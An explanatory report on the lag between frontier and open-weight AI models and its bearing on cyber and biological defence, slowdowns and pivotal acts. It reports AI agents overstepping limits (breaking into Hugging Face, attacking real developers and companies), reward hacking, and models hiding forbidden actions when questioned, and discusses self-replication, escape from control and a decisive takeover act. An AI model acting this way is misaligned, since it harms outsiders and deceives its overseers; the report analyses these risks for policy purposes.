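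Some open-weight developers also publish little about how they test their models. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reports that DeepSeek mentioned no safety evaluations in its documentation when it released V3.2 in December 2025. DeepSeek may have done them privately.

### The incidents of 2026 involved closed models

*AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of July 2026* (2026) summarises cases, which came to light that month, of AI agents attacking real organisations during tests of their hacking ability. A group of OpenAI agents coordinated to break into Hugging Face so that they could cheat on the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 used fake accounts and deceptive messages to attack real software developers. Claude models also broke into companies that they thought were part of a simulation.

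Some of these incidents are stronger evidence of misalignment than others. An agent that attacks a real company it mistakes for a simulated one may have made a factual error about what its developer permits. Breaking into Hugging Face to cheat on a test is harder to excuse, because the people who set the test would not have wanted it. It looks like reward hacking with far more serious consequences than usual, and it did not require any intent to harm.

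Less dramatic cheating is common. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), AISI found that every model it tested sometimes took forbidden or out-of-scope actions in its cyber evaluations. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. When questioned afterwards, the models often did not admit it.

Closed developers probably appear in so many of these cases partly because they have the most capable agents, test them heavily and publish some of what goes wrong. A similar incident involving a privately run copy of GLM-5.3 might never become public. The lack of known cases involving open-weight models is therefore weak evidence that they are safer. But the known cases show that keeping the weights private doesn't prevent an agent from attacking outsiders. For now, misalignment risk seems to depend more on how capable a system is, how its developer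 trained it and how much freedom it has than on who holds the weights.

Open weights also help researchers study the problem. Li and colleagues needed access to their models' internal representations, as did Drake and Eberstadt. The research group EleutherAI has built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit to study how reward hacking develops. Its *Investigating reward hacking* reports that, after fine-tuning, cheating spreads from one coding problem to others much more readily in OpenAI's gpt-oss models than in Alibaba's Qwen 3 models. Finding out why could help every developer, including those that don't release their weights.

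### Could a misaligned model behind the frontier cause a catastrophe?

A misaligned model would need much more than bad intentions to cause a catastrophe by itself. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) summarises METR's description of what an AI system would have to do to sustain itself without human help. It would have to earn or steal money, use that to get computing power, copy itself and adapt to unexpected problems. A model that managed all this would still need a way to do enormous damage, such as a biological weapon or control of important infrastructure.

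A rough calculation shows what copying would require. Suppose each copy makes *n* attempts to spread before someone shuts it down, and each attempt succeeds with probability *s*. The number of copies grows only if

*n* × *s* > 1

At Qwen3.6-27B's 33% success rate, each copy would need just over three attempts. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in only 6% of runs on the third type of server in Air and colleagues' experiment, and at that rate each copy would need about 17 attempts. The success rate *s* would be much lower on well-defended networks, and each failed attempt would increase the chance that someone noticed.

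Size also makes it harder for capable models to spread. The models that spread in these experiments are small enough to run on one or two processors, so many machines could host them, but they are much less capable than frontier models. A more capable model like Kimi K3 needs a whole cluster, whose owners are more likely to notice unauthorized use. This protection weakens as small models improve.

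Open weights matter most if a dangerous model spreads, because nobody can recall the copies. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) examines 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI. He rates five of them almost impossible to reverse, including the release of catastrophically dangerous models and the release of autonomous ones. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 processors, but running it takes only a few, so governments would have to monitor far more places.

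Barnett works at MIRI, which favours strict limits on AI development. He thinks that merely developing such a model would also be almost impossible to reverse, because even if its developer deleted it, other governments could not be sure that no copies remained. In his view, keeping the weights private makes the danger easier to contain but does not remove it.

More capable systems run by careful operators might contain a weaker misaligned one by finding and fixing the flaws it would use to spread, which lowers *s*, and by detecting its copies sooner, which lowers *n*. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system able to stop one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web reports that Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. They were arguing about human attackers,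 but an AI system would benefit from slow defenders in the same way. Better software security would also do little against a pathogen that a misaligned model had already helped someone make.

Containment also depends on the stronger systems doing what their developers want. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them, so a developer would need good evidence that similar agents are reliable before giving them free access to other organisations' networks to search for a rogue model.

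## Can defenders prepare before open-weight models catch up?

In cyber security, a well-staffed software company can probably fix many of the vulnerabilities a new model exposes before open-weight models catch up. Volunteer projects, hospitals and owners of old devices often can't, and attackers can choose to target them. Biology looks worse, because open-weight models are likely to catch up before some of the most important defences can be built.

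Under this plan, the leading developer trains a model with a dangerous ability, such as building exploits, and keeps it from the public. It gives early access to people who maintain important software, and they use the model to find and fix flaws. When someone later publishes an equally capable model, attackers who use it have fewer flaws left to exploit.

### Adapting instead of preventing the spread

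The AI policy researcher Helen Toner argued for this kind of plan in 2025. Her *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* responds to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI away from malicious people indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building in safeguards. Toner agrees with them about the danger but doubts that such controls could work for long.

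Toner's reason is that misuse depends on a fixed level of ability. Only a few companies can afford to train the best model in the world at any given time, so a government can monitor them. But once someone has built a model that can help a novice attack a power grid, building another gets cheaper every year. Toner says it often takes only a couple of years for something that needed a world-class computing cluster to run on a laptop with a good gaming chip. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium, until anyone with a large plot of land comes under suspicion because of the traces of uranium in its soil. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* argues that nuclear controls were enforceable, at enormous cost, because the weapons depend on enriched uranium.

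Toner would rather use the time before a capability spreads, which she calls an adaptation buffer, to make society harder to hurt. She also supports the current practice of keeping the newest models private for a while, and has found that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want only a delay of a year or two. Better forecasts would also help, because defenders who know what is coming can start before the leading developer has the capability.

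*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes what defenders could do in the time before open-weight models catch up. It divides the path to harm into five steps, which are the development of a capability, its spread, its harmful use, the initial harm and the wider damage. Adaptation targets the last three steps without trying to change the first two. If terrorists might attack a power grid, for example, governments can deter them by detecting and prosecuting intruders, the grid's operators can fix flaws so that an attack fails, and hospitals can install backup power so that fewer people die if one succeeds.

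Backup power helps whichever flaw the attacker finds, so it is a good investment when nobody knows how much time is left. But people often fail to take precautions even when they understand a danger. Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to act on smoking after its harms were widely known.

Toner limits the argument in two ways. She is pessimistic about society's chances if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years. She also does not apply the argument to AI systems that escape human control, because people have long experience with the misuse of dangerous tools but no experience with machines more capable than themselves.

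### How much time do defenders get?

The condition for success, *d* + *T* ≤ *L*, can be rearranged to show how much time defenders have to spare:

margin = (*L* − *d*) − *T*

Defenders have *L* − *d* to prepare, where *L* is the time an open-weight model takes to match the leader and *d* is the time defenders wait for access. If they need time *T*, their margin is *L* − *d* − *T*. AISI found a lag of four to seven months in cyber capabilities. If defenders get access at once and need six months, a figure used here only for illustration, the margin is between −2 and +1 months. A one-month delay in access would reduce the best-case margin to zero.

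The formula can be applied to Project Glasswing. Anthropic launched the project on 7 April 2026 by giving about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more would join. The date their preparation time ended depends on what counts as matching Mythos Preview. In August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which nearly tied with Mythos Preview at building exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine in the tests Kumari describes. Kimi K3.1 Pro, published on 4 November, was probably the first open-weight model to come close to Mythos Preview in general ability.

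| Group | Access from | Time until GLM-5.3 | Margin if *T* = 6 | Time until Kimi K3.1 Pro | Margin if *T* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 50 or so partners | 7 April | 4–5 months | −2 to −1 | 7 months | +1 |
| About 150 later organisations | 2 June at the earliest | 2–3 months | −4 to −3 | 5 months | −1 |

The later organisations lost almost two months of preparation time to *d*. Defenders outside the programme had to wait until 9 June for Claude Fable 5, and three days later Anthropic suspended that model for more than two weeks. A published lag therefore shows how long the best-connected defenders have to prepare, and most others have less time.

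### What Project Glasswing found

By the beginning of June, Anthropic's first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found about 2,000 bugs in its critical systems, 400 of them high or critical, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations had made public and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May.

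The best-documented success is Firefox. Claude Opus 4.6 helped Mozilla fix 22 security bugs in version 148. With an early version of Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws for version 150, according to its article *The zero-days are numbered*. Anthropic's own staff first got Mythos Preview on 24 February and Firefox 150 came out in April, so the work took two months at most.

Defenders may not have needed Mythos Preview for all this. Epoch AI points out that Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on them. The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program built into many other products, had already checked it with several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one more flaw, of low severity, and raised four false alarms.

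If older models could have found a flaw, an attacker with an older open-weight model could have found it too, so defenders had less time to prepare for that flaw than the lag behind Mythos Preview suggests. In some cases they may have had no time at all.

### What it fixed

The public record lists far fewer fixes than findings. Anthropic keeps a ledger of the flaws it reports to open-source projects. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, reports that the ledger held 37,966 findings as of 2 November 2026, of which 217, or about 0.6%, were marked as fixed. Since the beginning of September, Anthropic had added almost 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes.

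The 0.6% figure is much too low as a measure of the whole project. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis of the same numbers, explains that the ledger leaves out whatever partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own software. Mozilla's 271 fixes in one release outnumber all the fixes in the ledger. Some findings also needed no repair. Anthropic had marked 1,654 as duplicates and withdrawn another 419, and curl's maintainers rejected 19 of the 34 published reports about their program.

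Reports that turn out to be wrong still take up maintainers' time, and many maintainers are volunteers. A model can produce thousands of reports in the time a person takes to check a few. In response to an earlier status report, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost nothing had been patched. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he adds that he found something odd about the data and that Anthropic would not release the details needed to check it. Glasswing appears to have helped organisations that had engineers ready to act, but for open-source software it seems mostly to have moved the delay from finding flaws to fixing them.

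### How long does a fix take?

No single figure for *T* covers all software, because a flaw remains dangerous until someone finds it, developers write and release a fix, and users install it. The software industry's disclosure deadlines give a rough idea of *T*. Anthropic describes the convention of publishing a flaw 90 days after its discovery, or about 45 days after a fix if one is ready sooner. The 45 days are meant to give users time to update. If a fix were finished just before the 90-day deadline, the flaw would stay confidential until about four and a half months after discovery.

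Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after releasing the fixes, to protect people who are slow to update (*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, 2026).

The first fix may also fail. Help Net Security's *Incomplete security patches show hackers where to look next* (2026) reports that the share of open-source fixes later found to be broken rose about eightfold in 2026. The developers of Roundcube, a webmail program, fixed one flaw in March by blocking links to private addresses, but attackers could write the same addresses in other ways. The developers needed three more fixes to close those gaps, the last in August. The rise may partly reflect more people looking for broken fixes, but the affected software would still be vulnerable.

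| Case | Time needed | Margin with 4 to 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Mozilla's 271 fixes, up to release | 2 months at most | +2 to +5 |
| Industry deadline, with time to update | Up to 4.5 months | −0.5 to +2.5 |
| Roundcube, first fix to last | 5 months | −1 to +2 |
| A device nobody can update | Never | None |

The last row is a common case. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, Schneier expects AI to favour defenders in new software, but he notes that much of the software already in use has no security team and some of it can't be updated at all. He gives internet-connected household and industrial devices as an example. In Anthropic's tests, researchers using GLM-5.3 found exploitable flaws in wireless drivers and in the software of network devices, which many owners never update.

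### Why the slowest systems matter most

An average repair time hides these cases. Suppose 100 hospitals each have a 95% chance of finishing their updates before an open-weight model catches up. If their chances are independent, the probability that all of them finish is

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6%

On average, five hospitals would still be exposed, and an attacker with a cheap model can scan all 100 to find them.

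How bad that is depends on what an attacker can do with a few exposed systems. If ransomware shut down five hospitals, it would be a disaster for their patients but not for the country. In a power grid, though, an intruder may need only one way in to cause damage far beyond the company that left it open. For preventing a catastrophe, *T* is therefore the time the slowest critical system needs, and a government with a few months to prepare would do better to help the slowest critical systems than to improve the average. Which systems are critical varies with the danger, and there are few measurements of how long hospitals and power companies take to make repairs.

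### When a fix shows attackers where to look

Publishing a security fix can expose users to attack before they receive it. Firefox's code is public, so anyone can read a fix before Mozilla delivers it to users. This interval is called the patch gap. In the experiment by Ament and colleagues at Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 exploited the patch gap in all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. The resulting web page could read a file from a visitor's computer without any click, and the fastest attack took 12 hours.

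Each attack cost about $1,000, but an attacker starting from nothing would have paid more. The researchers spent over $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including building a realistic test environment. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a separate, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after the researchers reported it. Similar attempts on Chrome failed after the researchers spent about another $100,000. But neither Z.ai nor any other company hosting GLM-5.3 blocked the work, even though the researchers described it only as a security exercise.

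Keeping source code secret protects software less than it used to. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 21 fixes for the core of Windows, whose source code is not public, and the model built 8 complete attacks from them. Ament and colleagues expect the threat to grow, but they have not tested whether open-weight models can do the same.

Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. If a fix waits a full week for release, an attacker who needs two days to build an exploit still has five days to use it, and longer against people who don't install the update at once. Mozilla also plans to space out certain fixes. Thomas explains in *Firefox* that an attacker often has to break through two layers of the browser's defences, so Mozilla wants to avoid exposing fixes for both at once.

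The patch gap makes preparation harder in a way the formula does not show. When defenders use a leading model to fix thousands of flaws, the patches they publish also give attackers clues to those flaws. An open-weight model that is too weak to find the flaws alone may be able to exploit them with these clues. Anyone who updates late can therefore be attacked before open-weight models match the leader.

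### Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

Mozilla makes the strongest case for defenders. Attackers have the advantage as long as searching for flaws is expensive, because they need only one and can spend months looking for it, whereas defenders have to find them all. If a model can find nearly every flaw that a person could, defenders can search all their code and remove the flaws permanently, and attackers run out of targets.

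By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, a closed model available to a few specialists, had found 81 new critical flaws in Firefox code that Mozilla had already searched with several generations of leading models, according to Clubic's *OpenAI lance GPT-6 Cyber pour traquer les failles et tester leur exploitation*. In Linux, it built working exploits for 948 flaws, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same search tool. Defenders therefore have more flaws to fix each time a stronger model arrives, possibly before they have fixed the earlier ones.

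Before an open-weight model reaches the level of Mythos Preview, defenders only need to fix the flaws that a model at that level could find, not every flaw that GPT-6 Cyber can find. Defenders who keep up with each new list of flaws can stay ahead of open-weight models, but a company that falls one list behind will probably struggle to catch up.

Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agrees that the technology favours defenders, provided that they can write fixes and get them to users quickly. Digital Today reports that attackers were already attacking a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, 20 hours after its disclosure, and one in another program, Marimo, after less than ten. Experts quoted in Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) expect defenders to benefit in the long run but to trail attackers for the next two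 to three years. If they are right, four to seven months of preparation covers only a small part of that period.

Open-weight models also help defenders directly. Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into in July 2026, has used GLM-5.2 to defend itself. A defender who runs such a model privately doesn't have to worry that a classifier will mistake the analysis of an attack for an attack. Restricting open weights would take this tool away from defenders who can't get into programmes like Glasswing.

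Criminals also seem to adopt new models quickly. GLM-5.2 came out in June, and by 25 June hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around its refusals, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI seems to be right that ransomware gangs adapt faster than hospitals, at least for now. Hugging Face employs people who work with these models every day, and most hospitals don't. Clem Delangue argues that a defence against one attack can stop millions. His argument would be stronger if hospitals bought their defence from a security company that could update thousands of customers at once, but that company still couldn't update medical devices that only their manufacturers can change.

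### Biology

Biological defences are mostly slower because human bodies can't be updated like software. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and regulators first authorised a fully tested vaccine in December, about eleven months later, which was exceptionally fast. If open-weight models trail by four to eight months in biology, as they do in general, a *T* of eleven months gives a margin of −7 to −3 months. This is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the lag in biology, and it leaves out the time needed to make and distribute billions of doses.

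Vaccine developers would also have to guess which pathogen somebody will make, whereas Mozilla can use a leading model to find and fix the software flaw an attacker would use before the attack. Toner therefore favours defences that work against many pathogens, such as broad antiviral drugs, stockpiles of protective equipment and better disease monitoring. She says she is no expert and offers these only as a sketch.

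Screening orders for synthetic DNA could probably start sooner, because it relies mainly on software and rules. But it has the same weakness as patching, since a customer rejected by careful suppliers can look for a supplier that doesn't screen.

The preparation period for biology may also have begun long ago. Toner judged in 2025 that developers could already foresee models able to help novices create known pathogens, and that defensive work should begin at once. By July of that year, OpenAI was treating a released model as High risk in biology. If the general lag of four to eight months applies, open-weight models reached a similar level between November 2025 and March 2026. A country that starts stockpiling masks now would then be preparing for a capability that people may already be able to download.

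## Can the leader slow down, or act decisively, before others catch up?

A leading developer that slowed down alone could probably stay ahead of open-weight models for several months, but a closed rival might pass it within weeks. People who have said how much extra time they want for safety work usually ask for a year or more. To stop everyone else from building dangerous AI, the leader would need a large advantage in ability as well as time, and nobody has shown that a lead of a few months provides one.

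### Spending a lead on safety

In *Racing through a minefield*, Karnofsky (2022) compares AI developers to people racing across a minefield where a single mine can kill all of them. He assumes that developers may soon build AI that can automate scientific research, and that such a system could have dangerous aims. He also assumes that tests may fail to reveal those aims, because training a system not to misbehave may only teach it to wait until nobody can stop it. A developer that moves too fast could cause the disaster itself, but moving too slowly could leave the decision to someone less careful.

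Karnofsky hopes that the cautious developers will together always be strong enough to contain the others. They would lose that strength if they stopped developing AI, so he doesn't advise them to stop. He wants them to spend part of their lead on alignment research and on showing others how dangerous these systems can be. Once they have systems they can trust, he thinks they should deploy them quickly, for example to find security holes or to monitor other projects. He also suggests that two companies that both prefer to go slower could make a deal or even merge, as long as they don't break antitrust law.

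How much time this would take depends on who is willing to help. Greenblatt (2025) orders the plans in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* by how much political support they need.

| Plan | Who provides the time | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | 10 years |
| B | The US government, which secures a lead for American developers | 1 to 3 years |
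| C | The leading company, from its own lead | 2 to 9 months |
| D | Nobody; a small team inside the company works with limited computing power | No set period |

Plan C is the one that relies on the leading company, which would use its lead to make its AI systems trustworthy enough to take over the safety research. Greenblatt calls this a handoff and expects it to be "janky". The average open-weight lag of four months that Epoch AI measured is within his range of two to nine months, but a company with a two-month lead would have to attempt something very different from a company with a nine-month lead.

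### How long can a slowdown last?

Suppose the leader is *L* months ahead and slows to a fraction *s* of its followers' pace. After *t* months the leader has made *s* × *t* months of ordinary progress and the followers have made *t*. They draw level when *L* + *st* = *t*, so the slowdown can last

*t* = *L* / (1 − *s*)

With a four-month lead, the leader can stop completely for four months or work at half speed for eight.

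A developer with a four-month lead can use it up by pausing for four months or by working at half speed for eight. Both delay it by four months, because eight months at half speed produce only four months of progress. In general, working at a fraction *s* of normal speed for time *t* causes a delay of (1 − *s*) × *t*, which equals the lead, *L*, once the lead is used up. The developer can use its lead quickly or slowly, but only once. Slowing down may still be wiser than pausing, because safety researchers can then study newer models, which are closer to the ones they are worried about.

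The calculation changes if the followers slow down too. They get some of their progress from the leader, for instance by distilling its models, so they might have less to learn from once it slows. If they work at a fraction *f* of their normal pace, the slowdown lasts

*t* = *L* / (*f* − *s*)

If *f* is 0.8, a leader with a four-month lead can work at half speed for about 13 months before followers catch up, which would delay its own progress by almost seven months. The 0.8 is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how much followers depend on any one company. Several strong closed models are on the market, so followers could learn from another if the leader slowed down.

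A leader can sustain a small, permanent slowdown much more easily than a halt. Karnofsky considers a case where building a safe system takes only about 10% more effort than building a dangerous one. If that means 10% more time, the leader works at 91% of its followers' pace and a four-month lead lasts 44 months. He still finds this case nerve-wracking, because so many other developers could skip the extra 10%. A leader can probably do routine testing and careful training without quickly losing its lead, but it can't stop for as long as an unsolved research problem might take and still stay ahead. If tests can't reliably reveal dangerous aims, the leader also won't know when it has done enough safety work.

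### Closed rivals are closer than open-weight models

The leader can slow down only until the first follower catches up, and that follower is probably another closed developer. According to Epoch AI, 17 models held the top place on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) between February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and June 2026. The median model stayed on top for about seven weeks and none lasted 100 days, whereas GPT-4 had led for 352 days.

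A model's time at the top is only a rough measure of its developer's lead. Epoch AI counts models rather than companies, so a company ends its own model's lead whenever it releases a better one. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and its o1 for the next 98, so OpenAI kept first place for more than six months. OpenAI also replaced o3-pro with GPT-5 at the top, and GPT-5 with GPT-5 Pro. The typical lead must be longer than seven weeks when counted by company.

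Other features of the count could make leads look too short or too long. Epoch AI treats any higher score as a change at the top. GPT-5 Pro took first place from GPT-5 with a score only half a point higher, although the uncertainty range for each model is nine or ten points wide. If Epoch AI had counted only statistically significant changes, several leads would have been somewhat longer. The count also depends on release dates, so a company that releases its models immediately can appear to lead a rival that is still testing a more capable model.

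Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a similar picture. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he wrote in November 2026 that a few months at most usually separate the leading American companies from each other, and that their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to 12 months. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones on the ECI by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. That average is longer than the open-weight average of four months, or six by the strict rule, even though most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. But the seven-month average covers a much longer period.

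The next table uses these averages as if they were the leader's actual lead and assumes that nobody else slows down.

| Follower | Lead | Full stop lasts | Half speed lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed American rival, using the median time at the top | 7 weeks | 7 weeks | 14 weeks |
| Best open-weight model | 4 months | 4 months | 8 months |
| Best Chinese model | 7 months | 7 months | 14 months |

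The relevant row depends on who agrees to slow down. If the leader slows down alone, closed American rivals limit how long it can do so. If those rivals slow down too, the limit comes from open-weight and Chinese developers, which are largely the same companies. If the Chinese developers also joined, the limit would probably come from American open-weight models, which were about six months behind by Raschka's count.

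It also matters whether the developer that catches up publishes its weights. A closed rival can keep its own safeguards and still agree to slow down later. Once someone has published equally capable weights, no agreement between developers can take them back. Closed rivals probably limit a slowdown sooner than open-weight models do, but nobody can renegotiate the limit that open-weight models set.

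### Using a lead to act decisively

A developer might instead use its lead to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous system. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages that would let its holder dominate the world completely. He argues that whether a single AI project could get one depends on how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If this takes days or weeks, even a short lead might let the first project finish before the second one starts. If it takes years or decades, several projects would probably go through the change together. If it takes months, either outcome is possible.

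A leader may also choose not to use its advantage. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from its first test in July 1945 until the Soviet Union's in August 1949, and it did not use them to stop the Soviet programme. Bostrom discusses this case and suggests that an AI system might be more likely to use such an advantage than a human government was.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) that the leader must act decisively because its own restraint would achieve little. He expects that within two years of the first developer gaining the ability to destroy the world, about five others will have it too, followed by ever smaller groups. He therefore wants a pivotal act, a single large action that prevents anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His example is using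 an AI to destroy all the world's graphics processors, which he offers to show the scale of action he means and does not recommend as the actual plan.

Yudkowsky also doubts that any AI weak enough to be obviously safe could do something this large. The leader would therefore have to give enormous power to a system that is itself dangerous if anything is wrong with it. It would have to make that system trustworthy and then carry out the act before anyone else caught up:

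*T*(safety) + *T*(act) ≤ *L*

Each month the leader spends checking the system leaves one less month to use it, so anyone who doubts that four months is enough for the safety work alone has even more reason to doubt this plan.

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, objects that the intention can do harm long before anyone acts on it. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), he argues that a company planning to shut down other people's AI projects by force gives those people good reason to distrust it and race against it. He would rather have developers show the outside world what their systems can do and help legitimate institutions control the dangerous ones. He and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about those institutions, in which Yudkowsky has very little faith.

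The slowdown formula can account for Critch's worry. If rivals who feel threatened work 25% faster, a leader with a four-month lead can stay at half speed for about five months instead of eight. A company that wants to keep open the options of both slowing down and acting decisively may therefore lose some of the time it wanted for safety.

Open weights also make a decisive act harder, because the act has to reach everyone who could run a dangerous system. While only a few companies have such systems, the leader would have to reach only a small number of data centres, mostly in known locations. After someone publishes the weights, copies could be in any country, and the leader would have to monitor or disable a very large number of machines. It would need to act before the first such release or do something almost as drastic as Yudkowsky's example.

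### Does a fixed lag hide a growing advantage?

Someone who expects very fast progress can reply that months are the wrong unit. If some measure of capability doubles every *D* months, a leader that is *L* months ahead has an advantage of

2^(*L*/*D*)

A four-month lead makes the leader twice as capable as its followers if capability doubles every four months, and 16 times as capable if it doubles every month. If progress sped up that much, the published lag would still be four months, but the leader's real advantage would be eight times as large.

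Progress has not been nearly that fast so far. Mozilla calculated that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so a model with a four-month lead can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. But progress could speed up as AI systems do more of the work of building their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives this as the first of two reasons for slowing down. He believes AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because of its growing role in AI development.

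The reply depends on the lag staying at four months while everything else speeds up. If the follower were instead always half as capable as the leader, and capability doubled every month, the follower would be only one month behind. Faster progress shortens the lag when everyone has access to whatever is causing it. For example, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would be 7.5 months behind if the compute needed for a given capability fell tenfold each year, but only 4.6 months behind if it fell a hundredfold. The lag stays fixed only if the speed-up comes from something the followers don't get until later, such as an unreleased model that is very good at AI research.

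The leader could well stay ahead for a while. A company whose best model does most of its research would have a strong reason to keep the model to itself, and its competitors would not get the same help until they had built something similar. If one of them then published its model's weights, every other developer with enough hardware would get that help too.

Even if the leader's model can handle tasks 16 times as long as its rivals' models can, that might not be enough for a decisive act. The model would be much more useful, but it might still be unable to disable a rival's well-guarded data centre or find a hidden copy of some weights. A bigger advantage also does not help against dangers that arise once a model reaches a fixed level of ability.

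A growing advantage in ability also doesn't directly help a leader that wants to slow down. If it is four months ahead and stops, others catch up in four months, whether its AI was 2 or 16 times as capable as theirs when it stopped. The leader could benefit indirectly if its more capable AI did safety research faster, and Greenblatt's Plan C depends on this. But the company would then be relying on the systems whose safety it had stopped to check.

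The leader has other advantages that the lag does not measure. With ten times a follower's compute, it can run about ten times as many copies of a model of the same size. This helps with work that can be split into many parts, such as searching a large program for flaws, but it helps much less if each copy fails at the same step. The leader's compute advantage is probably much smaller over other closed developers than over the companies that publish weights.

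Unreleased models could extend the leader's lead. Anthropic's staff may have had Mythos Preview six weeks before its launch in April 2026, and companies may soon hold models back for longer. Elon Musk expects research to continue at the same speed but thinks companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. But the leader can't see its rivals' unreleased models either, so it could easily think it is still ahead when it isn't.

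Measurements so far show little sign that the leader's advantage is growing. Epoch AI estimated nearly the same gap in ECI points between the best closed and open-weight models in October 2025 and May 2026, and GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview within five months on one test of building exploits. But people still directed most AI research during this period, so these results can't show what would happen to the lag if AI systems took over that work.

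### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It dropped this promise in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling more capable models. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

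The slowdown formula supports part of this reasoning. A company that is level with its rival has no lead to use up, so if it pauses, the rival moves ahead, and the world may be worse off if the rival is less careful. But if every company reasons this way, none will pause, even if they would all prefer to. The condition of having a significant lead may also rarely be met, since the median model stays on top for about seven weeks. Anthropic decides for itself whether its lead is significant, and it has a commercial reason to conclude that it is not.

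Seven months later Amodei proposed that companies slow down together. His second reason for this, besides recursive self-improvement, was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He worries that within six to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take over much of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wants three things:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
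2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Besides catching mistakes, evaluators inside rival companies could tell a company whether those rivals are really slowing down. A company will be reluctant to slow down if it suspects that its rivals are only pretending to. If the closed companies all slowed by the same amount, none would lose its place to another, and the limit of a few weeks would disappear.

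Open-weight and Chinese developers would remain. Amodei believes that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time for alignment. That is longer than the six to 12 months he treats as the usual upper limit of the American lead over China. To gain an extra year at half speed, the American companies would have to keep going at that speed for two years. With a seven-month lead, they would stay ahead only if Chinese developers worked at no more than

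0.5 + 7/24 ≈ 79%

of their normal pace for the whole two years. Open-weight developers four months behind would have to slow to 67%.

Amodei supports slowing the followers by limiting exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, protecting models better against theft, and acting against unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. These measures might cut the followers' pace by a fifth, but there is no good evidence on the size of the effect. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the leaders despite the chip controls already in force.

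Lifland (2026), a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a year or two would not be nearly enough to get the risk very low. He thinks that would take many years of slower progress, and probably an international agreement, because the American lead over China is much too short. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He would resume only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

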